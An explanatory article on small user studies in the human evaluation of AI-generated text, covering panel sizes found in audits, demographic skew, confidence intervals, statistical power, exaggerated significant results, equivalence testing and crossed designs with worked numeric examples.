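# Small user studies in the human evaluation of AI text: sample size, demographic balance and what the results can support

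## What is a small user study of AI text, and how common is it?

In a human evaluation, people judge text that an AI system wrote, or researchers observe what people do with it. Researchers use human evaluation because there is no answer key for a good summary, a comforting reply or a funny story. Automatic scores and language models can also grade AI text, but human judgment remains the standard for checking both, though researchers don't always check. A small user study is a human evaluation with few participants, from two or three to perhaps two hundred. No particular number marks the boundary. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, warned against the "threshold myth", the belief that a sample becomes valid on reaching a certain size. Each added participant makes a study a little more informative, but the gain per person shrinks as the study grows.

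### A study with 24 people

Suppose a research team wants to know which of two systems, A and B, writes better summaries of news articles. The team recruits 24 people, and each person reads nine pairs of summaries. Each pair has one summary from each system, and the person picks the better one without knowing which system wrote which. The 24 people are the *participants*, whom papers also call raters, annotators, evaluators or users. Each pair is an *item*, and one person's choice on one pair is a *judgment*, so the study yields 216 judgments from 24 participants.

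The 24 people are the *sample*. The team studies them mainly to learn about a larger group, the *target population*, which here might be everyone who reads news in English. If the team recruited its own students because they were easy to reach, it has a *convenience sample*. If those students are younger than news readers in general, the sample also has a *demographic skew*.

The design is *within-subjects* because every participant judges both systems. In a *between-subjects* design, twelve people would rate only A's summaries and the other twelve only B's. A within-subjects design usually needs fewer people, since a harsh reader is harsh to both systems and this cancels out in the comparison.

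If 16 of the 24 participants choose A in most of their pairs, the estimate is two thirds, or 67%. Another 24 people from the same population would probably have produced a different figure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone, and here it is about 10 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses the same uncertainty as a range, here from about 47% to 82% (by Wilson's formula for shares). The method used to calculate the interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the target population were evenly split between A and B, and here it is about 0.15. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant, even though a two-to-one preference would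 look convincing.

These figures treat the 24 people, not the 216 judgments, as the units because nine choices by one person still reflect only that person's opinions.

### Three kinds of small study

Researchers use the word "small" for at least three rather different things.

One kind of small study is the annotator panel, in which two to five people judge many texts. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written surveys of scientific literature, had two doctoral students and one experienced researcher score 40 of these surveys to check whether language models could be trusted as graders. Agreement between the human evaluators averaged above 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree. This is reassuring about the scoring rubric, but the three evaluators had similar training, so their agreement doesn't show how other readers would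 have scored the same surveys.

A laboratory study has roughly 10 to 50 participants, and a researcher typically spends about an hour with each of them, in a room or on a video call. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) had 12 participants, who tried a writing tool. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design tricks, had 34 participants, who met the researchers on Zoom and compared pairs of chatbot conversations. These studies are small largely because each session takes time and money. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested a chatbot combined with a graphical interface. Each of the 33 participants whose data the researchers kept stayed for about an hour and a half and received $30, which adds up to about 50 hours of sessions, not counting analysis.

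Online studies with 50 to 200 participants are cheaper per person because people take part through a web page and often stay only a few minutes. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 441 evaluations from 115 people, an average of fewer than four each. The evaluations covered the whole collection of texts, with an average of 2.21 ratings per text. Any conclusion about a single text therefore rests on about two people's ratings, even though 115 people rated the collection as a whole.

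The three designs suit different questions. If trained people can find a right answer, such as whether a summary contains an invented fact, three careful annotators may be enough, and recruiting a hundred members of the public could make the results less accurate. If the question is what readers prefer, three annotators can still provide a lot of information about the texts, but very little about readers in general.

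### How many annotators sit on a panel

The best count of annotator panels comes from *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of papers from the main natural language processing conferences. They started with 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 and used keywords, then a vote among three language models, to find 1,891 that dealt with longer generated text and included human evaluation. They read 356 of the 2024 and 2025 papers in this set by hand, and 284 qualified. Five coders answered 37 questions about each paper. They gave credit for even a little information on a point, so the audit may understate the gaps in reporting.

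Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was 3. Three was also the most common number (32% of these papers), followed by two (20%). None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to set its sample size. A power analysis calculates, before a study starts, how large a sample it needs to have an acceptable chance (called power, and usually set at 80%) of finding a statistically significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Only 9% of the papers gave a standard error, a confidence interval or a similar measure of spread for their human results.

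Many papers also omit basic information about their annotators. Mei and colleagues found that 23% of papers didn't report the number of annotators and 29% didn't report anything about who they were. Among papers with at least some details, half used people described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Education was the most frequently reported detail, at 48%. Only 12% of this group reported gender, which is fewer than one in ten of all the papers, and 9% reported country of residence, so readers usually can't tell whether a panel was skewed.

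The median "sample size" in the audit was 170 annotated texts, with a range from 10 to 23,040. A typical paper might have three annotators and 170 texts, which gives it a sample of 170 for studying how the system's outputs vary but only three for studying how readers vary. Someone who sees "n = 170" in an abstract could easily mistake it for a survey of 170 people.

Some of the audit's percentages could well be off by a few points, for two reasons. On a trial set of five papers, the coders agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, which is only moderate. Where a paper contained several human evaluations, the coders looked only at the first. Such errors are unlikely to have turned a true median of 30 into a reported median of 3.

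Evaluation panels are often small even in medicine, where the stakes are high. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people assessed medical answers or documents from language models. According to their table of panel sizes, 47 of the 71 studies had five evaluators or fewer, and 22 had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. Two earlier reviews, both from 2024, also found small panels. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reported exactly two expert evaluators in 43 of 89 studies. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reported a median of four evaluators for patient education and two for clinical decision support, where a model helps a doctor choose a diagnosis or treatment.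 Panels were typically smaller for decision support, the riskier use, probably because qualified evaluators for it are scarce and expensive.

Human evaluation is becoming less common, but small panels are no less important. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using language models as judges rose from almost nothing to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked such a judge against people. When researchers do run that check, they often compare the judge with a small panel like those described above. The judge may then grade many thousands of texts, so the peculiarities of three annotators can affect how all of them are graded.

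### How many people take part in user studies

Laboratory studies of how people use computers typically had small samples long before chatbots. Caine reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, and found 560 user studies that stated their number of participants. The studies had between 1 and 916,000 participants, with a median of 18. The most common number was 12, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 people. With extreme cases excluded, the median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones. In-person experiments averaged 17 people for within-subjects designs and 26 for between-subjects designs. Men outnumbered women, by about ten to seven in the average in-person study. Only 58% of the papers gave any measure of age.

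In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) later extracted statistics from 1,692 CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023 and found a higher median sample size of 40. They included only papers with statistical tests, whereas Caine also counted interviews and field observation, which tend to involve fewer people, so the higher median does not show that studies had doubled in size.

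Recent reviews show that user studies of language models have sample sizes close to those of earlier user studies. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 48 papers on systems that let people work with charts and other data displays through a language model. Twenty-five of the papers included a user study, with a median of 12 participants and a mean of 13.8. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on tools that help people track and reflect on their emotions. In 60% of these papers the study had 25 participants or fewer, and in another 22% it had between 26 and 50. The participants were mostly young and affiliated with a university, though 22% of the papers did not report ages.

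Some studies are larger. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of research on what ChatGPT is like to use, covered 64 studies with a total of 15,759 participants, or about 246 per study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 studies of how people respond to explanations from AI and other information systems. Their samples ranged from 3 to 680 people with a mean of 95, but 81 of the 121 had fewer than 100, so a minority of large studies raises the mean. This roughly fits Caine's split between in-person and remote work. A study can include hundreds of participants if they only have to answer questions on a screen, but a dozen or two is normal when they have to learn a new tool while someone watches.

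### Noise and bias

A sample can fail in two ways. The first is having too few people, which makes the result noisy. Another sample from the same population would give a different result, and nobody can predict in which direction. Adding people reduces this noise slowly. Quadrupling the sample from 24 to 96 participants would halve the standard error in the example above, from about 10 points to about 5.

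If the sample has the wrong mix of people, the result is biased, meaning that it leans in the same direction however often the team repeats the study. A team that recruits 2,400 of its students instead of 24 will learn very precisely what its students prefer. If other news readers prefer something else, the confidence interval will narrow around the wrong number, because its formula includes the number of participants but not who they are.

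*MAESTRO* shows that a study can have enough participants to limit noise and still draw them from a narrow group. The researchers ran a power analysis, which none of the 284 papers in the audit had done, and found that they needed 24 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. They raised the target to 32 so that they could balance the order of the tasks, recruited 36 to allow for losses, and kept 33. All 33 were students at the researchers' own university, and 30 of them were under 35. The power analysis could not have prevented this, because it only estimates how many participants a study needs.

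A sample that differs from the target population biases the results only if the groups it over- or under-represents judge the text differently. The 12 people who tried the writing tool in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* were between 24 and 37 years old, were recruited through social networks and word of mouth, and all used language models every day. They are a sensible group for studying how practised users take to the tool, but a poor one for studying newcomers. Linxen (2021) reported that 73% of findings at CHI between 2016 and 2020 were based on Western participants, who represent less than 12% of the world's population. How much this geographic skew matters for AI text depends on whether readers elsewhere would judge it differently, which these percentages don't show.

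With a panel of three, the effects of small sample size and demographic imbalance are hard to tell apart. Three people cannot reproduce a population's mix of ages, genders and education. If the three lean towards one system, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the cause is the panelists' backgrounds or chance.

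## How precise is a result from a few dozen people, and what differences can it detect?

Researchers can use standard formulas to calculate the noise in a small sample before they recruit anyone. The formulas assume that participants are drawn at random from the target population and that each person contributes one vote, or one difference between two ratings. A convenience sample isn't random, so the figures below show the minimum uncertainty to expect.

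### Confidence intervals for votes

Suppose 30 people each read one pair of summaries and 20 of them prefer system B. The estimate is 67%. The standard error of a share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of participants. Here it comes to 8.6 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side and runs from about 50% to 84%. The Wilson interval has a longer formula:

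(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval runs from about 49% to 81%. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, although that share is uncertain. Wilson's formula instead calculates a standard error for each possible true share, and includes every share that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 67%. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the probabilities of each possible vote count directly and is slightly wider, from 47% to 83%.

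The range is wide whichever formula the team uses. This vote could have come from an evenly split population or from one in which four in five people prefer B.

The choice of formula matters much more for rare events. Suppose 30 people each chat with a system and none of them meets a harmful answer. With p = 0, the Wald standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that harmful answers never occur. But if one user in ten met a harmful answer, a sample of 30 would include no such users 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and if the true rate were one in twenty, this would happen 21% of the time. The Wilson interval has an upper limit of 11% and the exact interval one of 12%. As an approximation, after zero cases among n people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which here is 10%.

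Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data. They drew true success rates at random, generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal rate at every sample size. The paper is about benchmark questions, but the same arithmetic applies to 30 people who each cast one vote.

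Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger comparison with true rates from 2% to 98%. With 30 observations, the Wilson interval contained the truth 95.9% of the time and the Wald interval 80.3%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the data, did no better, at 79.7%. If all 30 answers are "no", every redrawn sample is also all "no", so the interval has zero width. The exact interval averaged 97.6% across sample sizes, so it is safe but a little wider than necessary.

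The Wald interval is much less reliable when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. With 30 people and a true share of 50%, it works about as well as Wilson's and contains the true share 96% of the time, but with a true share of 5% its coverage drops to 78%. Reporting a Wald interval is therefore a small mistake for a 60% preference but a serious one for a 2% error rate.

### Confidence intervals for ratings

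When participants give ratings instead of votes, the team subtracts each person's rating of A from the same person's rating of B and averages the differences. The interval is

mean difference ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, and t is a multiplier slightly above 1.96 that allows for having to estimate s from few people. With 24 participants t is 2.07. If s is 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the standard error is 0.245 and the interval extends about 0.5 points to each side. An average advantage of 0.4 points for B would then come with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a large advantage.

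On average, this formula works in small samples even though ratings from 1 to 5 do not follow a bell curve. In Arawjo's simulations of paired ratings, the t interval contained the true difference 94.2% of the time with 15 pairs and 94.8% with 30. The worst scenario gave only 74%, so the method needs care with unusual data, for example when almost everyone gives both systems the same rating. Bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, containing the true difference 91.3% of the time with 15 pairs. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, two common significance tests for paired ratings, both kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

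### Power, step by step

A confidence interval shows how precise a finished study's result is, while power is the chance that a planned study will detect a difference of a given size. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), 65% of all people prefer system B, and a team asks 25 people which system they prefer.

The team first needs to know how many votes would make B's lead statistically significant. If the population were evenly split, a study of 25 people would produce a result of 18 to 7 or more lopsided, in either direction, 4.3% of the time, and a result of 17 to 8 or more lopsided 10.8% of the time. The conventional cutoff is 5%, so B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%.

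If B's true share is 65%, the chance that it gets at least 18 votes is 31%, according to the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. About seven studies in ten would therefore miss a real preference, even if all were carefully run. With 100 people, the threshold falls to 61% of the votes and the chance of detecting the preference rises to 83%.

The table gives exact results for other sample sizes. The last column, rounded to the nearest whole point, shows the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true split that a study would detect at least 80% of the time.

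| Participants | 95% Wilson interval if half choose B | Votes B needs for significance | Power if 65% of the population prefer B | Smallest split detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% to 75% | 10 (83%) | 15% | 87 to 13 |
| 24 | 31% to 69% | 18 (75%) | 21% | 80 to 20 |
| 25 | 32% to 68% | 18 (72%) | 31% | 77 to 23 |
| 30 | 33% to 67% | 21 (70%) | 36% | 75 to 25 |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 33 (66%) | 51% | 71 to 29 |
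| 100 | 40% to 60% | 61 (61%) | 83% | 65 to 35 |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 115 (57.5%) | 99% | 61 to 39 |

The jump between 24 and 25 participants occurs because votes are whole numbers, so the test can rarely use its full 5% allowance for false positives. It uses only 2.3% with 24 people and 4.3% with 25. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which lets it use more of the allowance. With 24 people, it lowers the threshold to 17 votes and raises the power from 21% to 36%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for paired yes-or-no data, and in those simulations its average rate of false positives stayed below 5%.

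For ratings, the minimum detectable difference at 80% power is roughly 2.8 standard errors, a rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies to its own results. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power. With 24 people, the study in the rating example could detect a difference of about 0.7 points. If the team instead split them into two groups of 12, each rating a different system, and ratings within each group also had a standard deviation of 1.2, the minimum detectable difference would be about 1.4 points.

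Researchers often express differences in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. According to a table in *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, two separate groups of 20 people have 34% power to detect a medium effect, and two groups of 80 have 88%. The chatbot study *Mind the Style* (2026) expected effects between 0.25 and 0.40, calculated that an effect of 0.3 would take 170 to 180 people in each group, and tested 470 people across three versions of its chatbot. A within-subjects study with 17 participants, Caine's average for in-person experiments, has about 49% power for a medium effect and 87% for a large one, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. (Caine's paper gives 0.49 as the power for a large effect, but that figure fits a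 medium one.)

### Power by simulation

Many evaluations have no simple formula, because several annotators rate the same texts and differ in how strict they are. Card and colleagues proposed a general procedure that works for almost any design:

1. Choose the statistical test in advance.
2. Write down assumptions about the data, including the size of the true difference and how much raters and texts vary.
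3. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size from these assumptions and run the test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction is the power.

Step 2 is the hard part because nobody knows the true difference beforehand. Card and colleagues advise trying a range of values. Simulating the example of 65% and 25 people only requires drawing 25 votes at a time, but a realistic simulation of ratings requires assuming values for seven quantities.

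They applied the procedure to the human evaluations of their day. In 41 papers from a 2019 language-processing conference, they found 117 comparisons in which people had rated a new system against the best older one. The most common design used three raters and 100 texts. For realistic simulations, they used several large public datasets to estimate how much raters and texts vary. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, the common design was underpowered unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point scale). With less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on a five-point scale) still required ten or more ratings for each of the 100 texts.

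The systems in those papers are long obsolete, but the study design is still in use. The typical panel in the audit by Mei and colleagues was no larger, though it judged somewhat more texts. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, reached a similar conclusion with real human judgments of news summaries. Studies at that time typically used 50 to 100 texts, which gave 80% power only when one system scored far higher than the other. For two systems with similar scores, power was about 20% with 100 texts and about 50% with 500.

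### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with low power often misses real differences and tends to exaggerate those it detects. In the study with 25 people and a true share of 65%, a result in B's favour must reach at least 72% to be significant, so every significant result for B is too high. These results average 76%, which makes a true *preference margin* (the distance from an even split) of 15 points appear as 26. With 100 people, the significant results average between 66% and 67%, and the exaggeration almost disappears.

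The standard terms for this problem come from *Beyond Power Calculations* by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014). A type M (magnitude) error is an exaggerated estimate. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, which in the example is 26/15, or about 1.7. A type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction.

Sign errors are negligible when 65% of people prefer B, but sign errors and exaggeration both grow quickly as the true difference shrinks. If only 55% prefer B and a team again asks 25 people, about 7% of such studies reach significance. In those studies, the winning system's share is on average 24 points above 50%, when the true margin is 5 points. That is an exaggeration ratio of almost 5, and in about one in twelve of these studies the wrong system wins. An example by Gelman and Carlin, which *A Practical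 Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) retells, is more extreme. With a power of 6%, the significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

Ratings behave in the same way. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) works through a study with 33 people in each of two groups and a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The power is 13%, and only estimates beyond 0.49 standard deviations in either direction are significant. At this power, significant estimates are on average about 2.9 times the size of the true effect, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). The small sample is therefore a reason to expect a significant estimate to be too large, so reaching significance in such a study doesn't show that the effect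 is strong.

A confidence interval can still mislead readers when a result is significant, because its 95% guarantee applies to all studies, not to the significant ones alone. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) found that when power is below 50%, the intervals from significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the study of 25 people with a true share of 55%, the Wilson interval contains the true share in only about 55% of the significant results. The paper also warns about pilot studies, because researchers often use their significant results to plan a larger trial, and an inflated estimate makes that trial too small.

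The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it would vanish if researchers published and readers noticed every result. The strength of this selection in practice is harder to establish. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) compared 396 results and found that studies with less power reported larger effects, with a moderate correlation of −0.34. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would researchers who sensibly use small samples when they expect a large effect. In the 2019 language-processing papers, Card and colleagues found only a slight correlation of −0.07, which chance could easily explain. The exaggeration ratios above are therefore a good reason for caution about the size of any single significant effect from a small study, but they don't show how inflated the literature on AI text is as a whole.

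### How large are the differences between systems?

Small samples would do little harm if AI systems usually differed a lot. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared the number of votes that studies need with the preference margins found in large collections of human votes. For a 5% significance level and 90% power, the approximate number of votes is

n ≈ 2.63 / margin²

where the margin is a fraction, such as 0.15 for a split of 65 to 35. The 2.63 is (1.96 + 1.28)² divided by 4, and for 80% power it falls to 1.96. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes. A split of 70 to 30 takes about 66 votes, 60 to 40 takes 263, and 55 to 45 takes more than 1,000. Thirty votes are enough only for a split near 80 to 20.

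These numbers are a best case. They leave out ties, in which a person has no preference, and they treat every vote as independent.

Lee's main data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, the median margin over an even split was 0.32, or about 82 votes to 18. So for half of the pairs, a study of a few dozen people would have been enough to identify the preferred model.

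Close contests are the hardest to detect. Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, which means a split no wider than 60 to 40. The median margin among these six was 0.072, which would take about 500 votes to detect. In MT-Bench, a test with a fixed set of questions, 3 of 15 pairs were this close, and the median number of votes needed was almost 1,900. In a collection of votes on computer code, 41% of pairs were close.

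Thirty-four pairs is a small sample. Even if the pairs were independent, the Wilson interval around the 17.6% would run from about 8% to 34%. Lee also points out that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the well-sampled pairs probably include too few close ones. Researchers more often need a study to learn whether a new version is better than the last, or whether a changed prompt helps, than to compare a strong model with a weak one. These differences are likely to be smaller than the typical gap between two models on a public site.

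### When a study finds no difference

If the 30 votes split 15 to 15, the interval runs from 33% to 67%, so the population might prefer either system by two to one. A study with this little power would often find "no significant difference" even if a difference existed, so that finding is weak evidence that people like the two systems equally well. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few votes rather than from equal systems.

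Some papers calculate power after the fact, using the difference they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this, because the calculation merely restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the sample size. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each made 620 evaluations of ten models. The paper justified its sample partly on the grounds that it had more than 99% power to detect the very large difference it had observed. That figure shows only that the observed difference was large compared with the noise. The paper also gives the power for a medium effect, which is more useful because it doesn't depend on the result.

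To support a claim that two systems are about equally good, researchers need an *equivalence test*. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, they first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and they should justify this limit before they see the data. They then test whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction. At the 5% level, the systems count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limit in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has its own 5% error rate.

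Suppose the team with 24 people, whose paired ratings had a standard error of 0.245, decided beforehand that differences under half a point don't matter. For a 90% interval, the multiplier at this sample size is 1.71, so the interval extends 0.42 points to each side of the average difference. If that average is 0.05 points, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.47. That is within the limits of −0.5 and 0.5, so the team can report equivalence. The two tests also support equivalence, because the estimate is 2.2 standard errors above the lower limit (p of about 0.02) and 1.8 below the upper one (p of about 0.04), and both p-values are under 0.05.

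If the average difference is instead 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62, and the result is inconclusive. The interval contains zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond 0.5, so the study doesn't establish equivalence either.

An inconclusive outcome like this is normal at this sample size. The interval fits inside the limits only if the observed average is within 0.08 points of zero, which would happen only about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 participants. Votes contain less information than ratings, so they require larger samples. Thirty votes cannot show that a preference lies between 40% and 60%, because even an exactly even split would need about 65 votes to show it. For an 80% chance of showing it when the population is evenly split, a study needs over 200.

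Whether two systems count as equivalent depends heavily on the limit chosen. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used listeners' ratings on a five-point scale to compare a small model that adjusts sound from spoken or written requests with the larger GPT-4o mini. The limit was 0.25 points, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent. The interval lies entirely above zero, which suggests that a small difference may well exist. Equivalence means only that any difference is probably smaller than the limit, so the result offers little reassurance to a reader who cares about a difference of 0.2 points.

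*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its limit at 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for limits of 5 and 7 points. Neither reason shows that a reader would miss a 3-point difference, but stating them lets others judge the choice.

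A limit chosen after seeing the data can't establish equivalence, because some limit will always be wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated such limits from its data, but treated them only as ruling out effects above a certain size, not as establishing equivalence. Where a limit was too wide to be useful, the paper called the result inconclusive.

Researchers without an agreed limit can still report what their study could detect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 people on whether talking to a chatbot shifts their values, gives the minimum detectable difference next to every null result. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) had 100 participants compare methods meant to help chatbots understand what users think and want. It calculated that 30 to 37 people per group would give 80% power to detect even weak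 agreement about which method was best, and it recruited 50 per group. When no strong and consistent preference emerged, the paper concluded that any differences were probably subtle. This is a much better argument than a bare "no significant difference", although a confidence interval would have shown more directly how large a difference the data allowed.

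## Can more texts or more ratings make up for too few people?

Giving the same few participants more texts to read makes a result more precise, but the improvement soon levels off if the conclusion is meant to apply to people in general. Adding texts is still tempting because recruiting another participant takes time and money, while an AI system can write another hundred summaries in minutes.

Suppose 24 people each rate summaries of the same 10 news articles on a five-point scale, with one summary of each article by system A and one by system B. Subtracting each person's rating of A from their rating of B for the same article gives 240 differences, but these are not independent. If one participant likes short summaries and B writes short ones, all 10 of that person's differences will lean towards B. If A got a name wrong in its summary of one article, all 24 people's differences for that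 article will lean towards B. A different 24 people or 10 articles would have brought different leanings, and an analysis that treats the 240 differences as independent leaves out this uncertainty.

### The arithmetic of a crossed design

Statisticians call this a *crossed design* because every participant judges every text. Each observed difference is the sum of four parts: the true average difference between the systems, the person's own leaning, the text's own leaning, and a residual for everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one reader's unusual reaction to one text. The standard error of the average is

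√(person variance / people + text variance / texts + residual variance / judgments)

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Take a person variance of 0.25, a text variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 1.0. People's leanings then typically differ from the average by half a point, and so do the leanings of texts. With 24 people and 10 texts, the three terms are 0.0104, 0.0250 and 0.0042. They add up to 0.0396, and the square root is about 0.20.

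The naive calculation adds the three variances and then divides the total, 1.5, by 240, giving a standard error of 0.08. If the systems were equally good, a team using this figure would find a significant difference about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The table compares four designs. The last column shows how many independent judgments, each by a different person on a different text, would give the same precision.

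| Design | Judgments | Naive standard error | Actual standard error | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 people, 10 texts | 240 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 38 |
| 24 people, 100 texts | 2,400 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 113 |
| 240 people, 10 texts | 2,400 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 57 |
| 3 people, 1,000 texts | 3,000 | 0.022 | 0.290 | 18 |

Going from 10 texts to 100 with the same 24 people reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.12. Differences between people then account for almost four fifths of the remaining variance, so adding more texts could not bring the standard error below 0.10.

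Recruiting 240 people for the original ten texts helps less, even though it produces just as many judgments. The standard error falls only to 0.16, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten texts. Whether a study is short of texts or of people, adding more of the other does little to reduce the error.

The panel of three gives the least precise result despite having the most judgments. Its standard error of 0.29 is 13 times the naive figure, and almost all of that error comes from differences between people. With a thousand texts, the study can measure these three people's preferences very accurately, but the extra texts don't reduce the error from sampling only three people. With so few people, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is about 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 1.2 points in each direction on a five-point scale.

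These results depend on the assumed variances, and actual variances differ from task to task. If the variance between people were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the standard error for three people and 1,000 texts would be 0.13.

### How often researchers ignore the problem

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, examined 95 human evaluations from papers on automatic summarization published between 2017 and 2019. Most papers that tested for significance used t-tests or analysis of variance, which assume independent judgments, but in almost all the studies the same annotator judged several summaries from the same system.

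Most papers gave the number of texts and the number of judgments per text, but these figures don't show how many people took part. If 100 texts got three judgments each, three people could have read everything or 300 people could have read one text each. Only 26 of the 95 studies described the design in full, and almost all of those had a few annotators judge every summary.

Steen and Markert first collected ratings from 60 people and estimated how much the ratings varied across annotators and documents. They then simulated studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and varied the number of annotators from 3 to 300. Standard statistical tests produced false positives up to roughly 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and the problem was worse with few annotators.

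Lee's formula requires 263 independent votes for a 60 to 40 preference. If 26 people cast ten votes each, the study would generally have less power than intended, because votes from the same person tend to be related.

### Why adding people eventually stops helping

Psychologists met this problem long before AI text, in experiments where people respond to a set of words, faces or pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, found that in crossed designs with a fixed set of items, power typically levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the items and may be low.

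If the true difference between A and B is 0.4 points and the variances are those used above, a study with ten texts has a power of just under 50% with 24 people, about 60% with 240 people and about 62% with an unlimited number of people. Power levels off because adding people cannot rule out the possibility that the ten texts favour one system by chance.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), a later review by the same researchers, plots this ceiling for a medium effect when each item belongs to only one of the two conditions. If items account for 30% of the total variance, the maximum power is about 20% with 8 items and 70% with 32. If they account for 10%, the maximum with 32 items is about 99%. The review also cites a summary of research on detecting lies, in which studies had an average of 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

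Repeating a study with new participants and the same texts therefore leaves an important source of error, the choice of texts. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should also use new items, and often more of them. If B won because the original ten articles happened to suit it, B will probably win again however many new people read the same articles.

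### Giving people different texts

A team can use more texts without asking anyone to read more. If each of the 24 participants reads ten texts of their own, the study covers 240 texts and the standard error is

√(0.25/24 + (0.25 + 1.0)/240) = 0.125

This is nearly as good as the 0.115 from having all 24 people read the same 100 texts, and it takes a tenth of the reading. Judd and colleagues show that such a design is always more powerful than a crossed one with the same number of responses per person. They caution that researchers may not find enough items, but this is rarely a problem with AI summaries of news articles.

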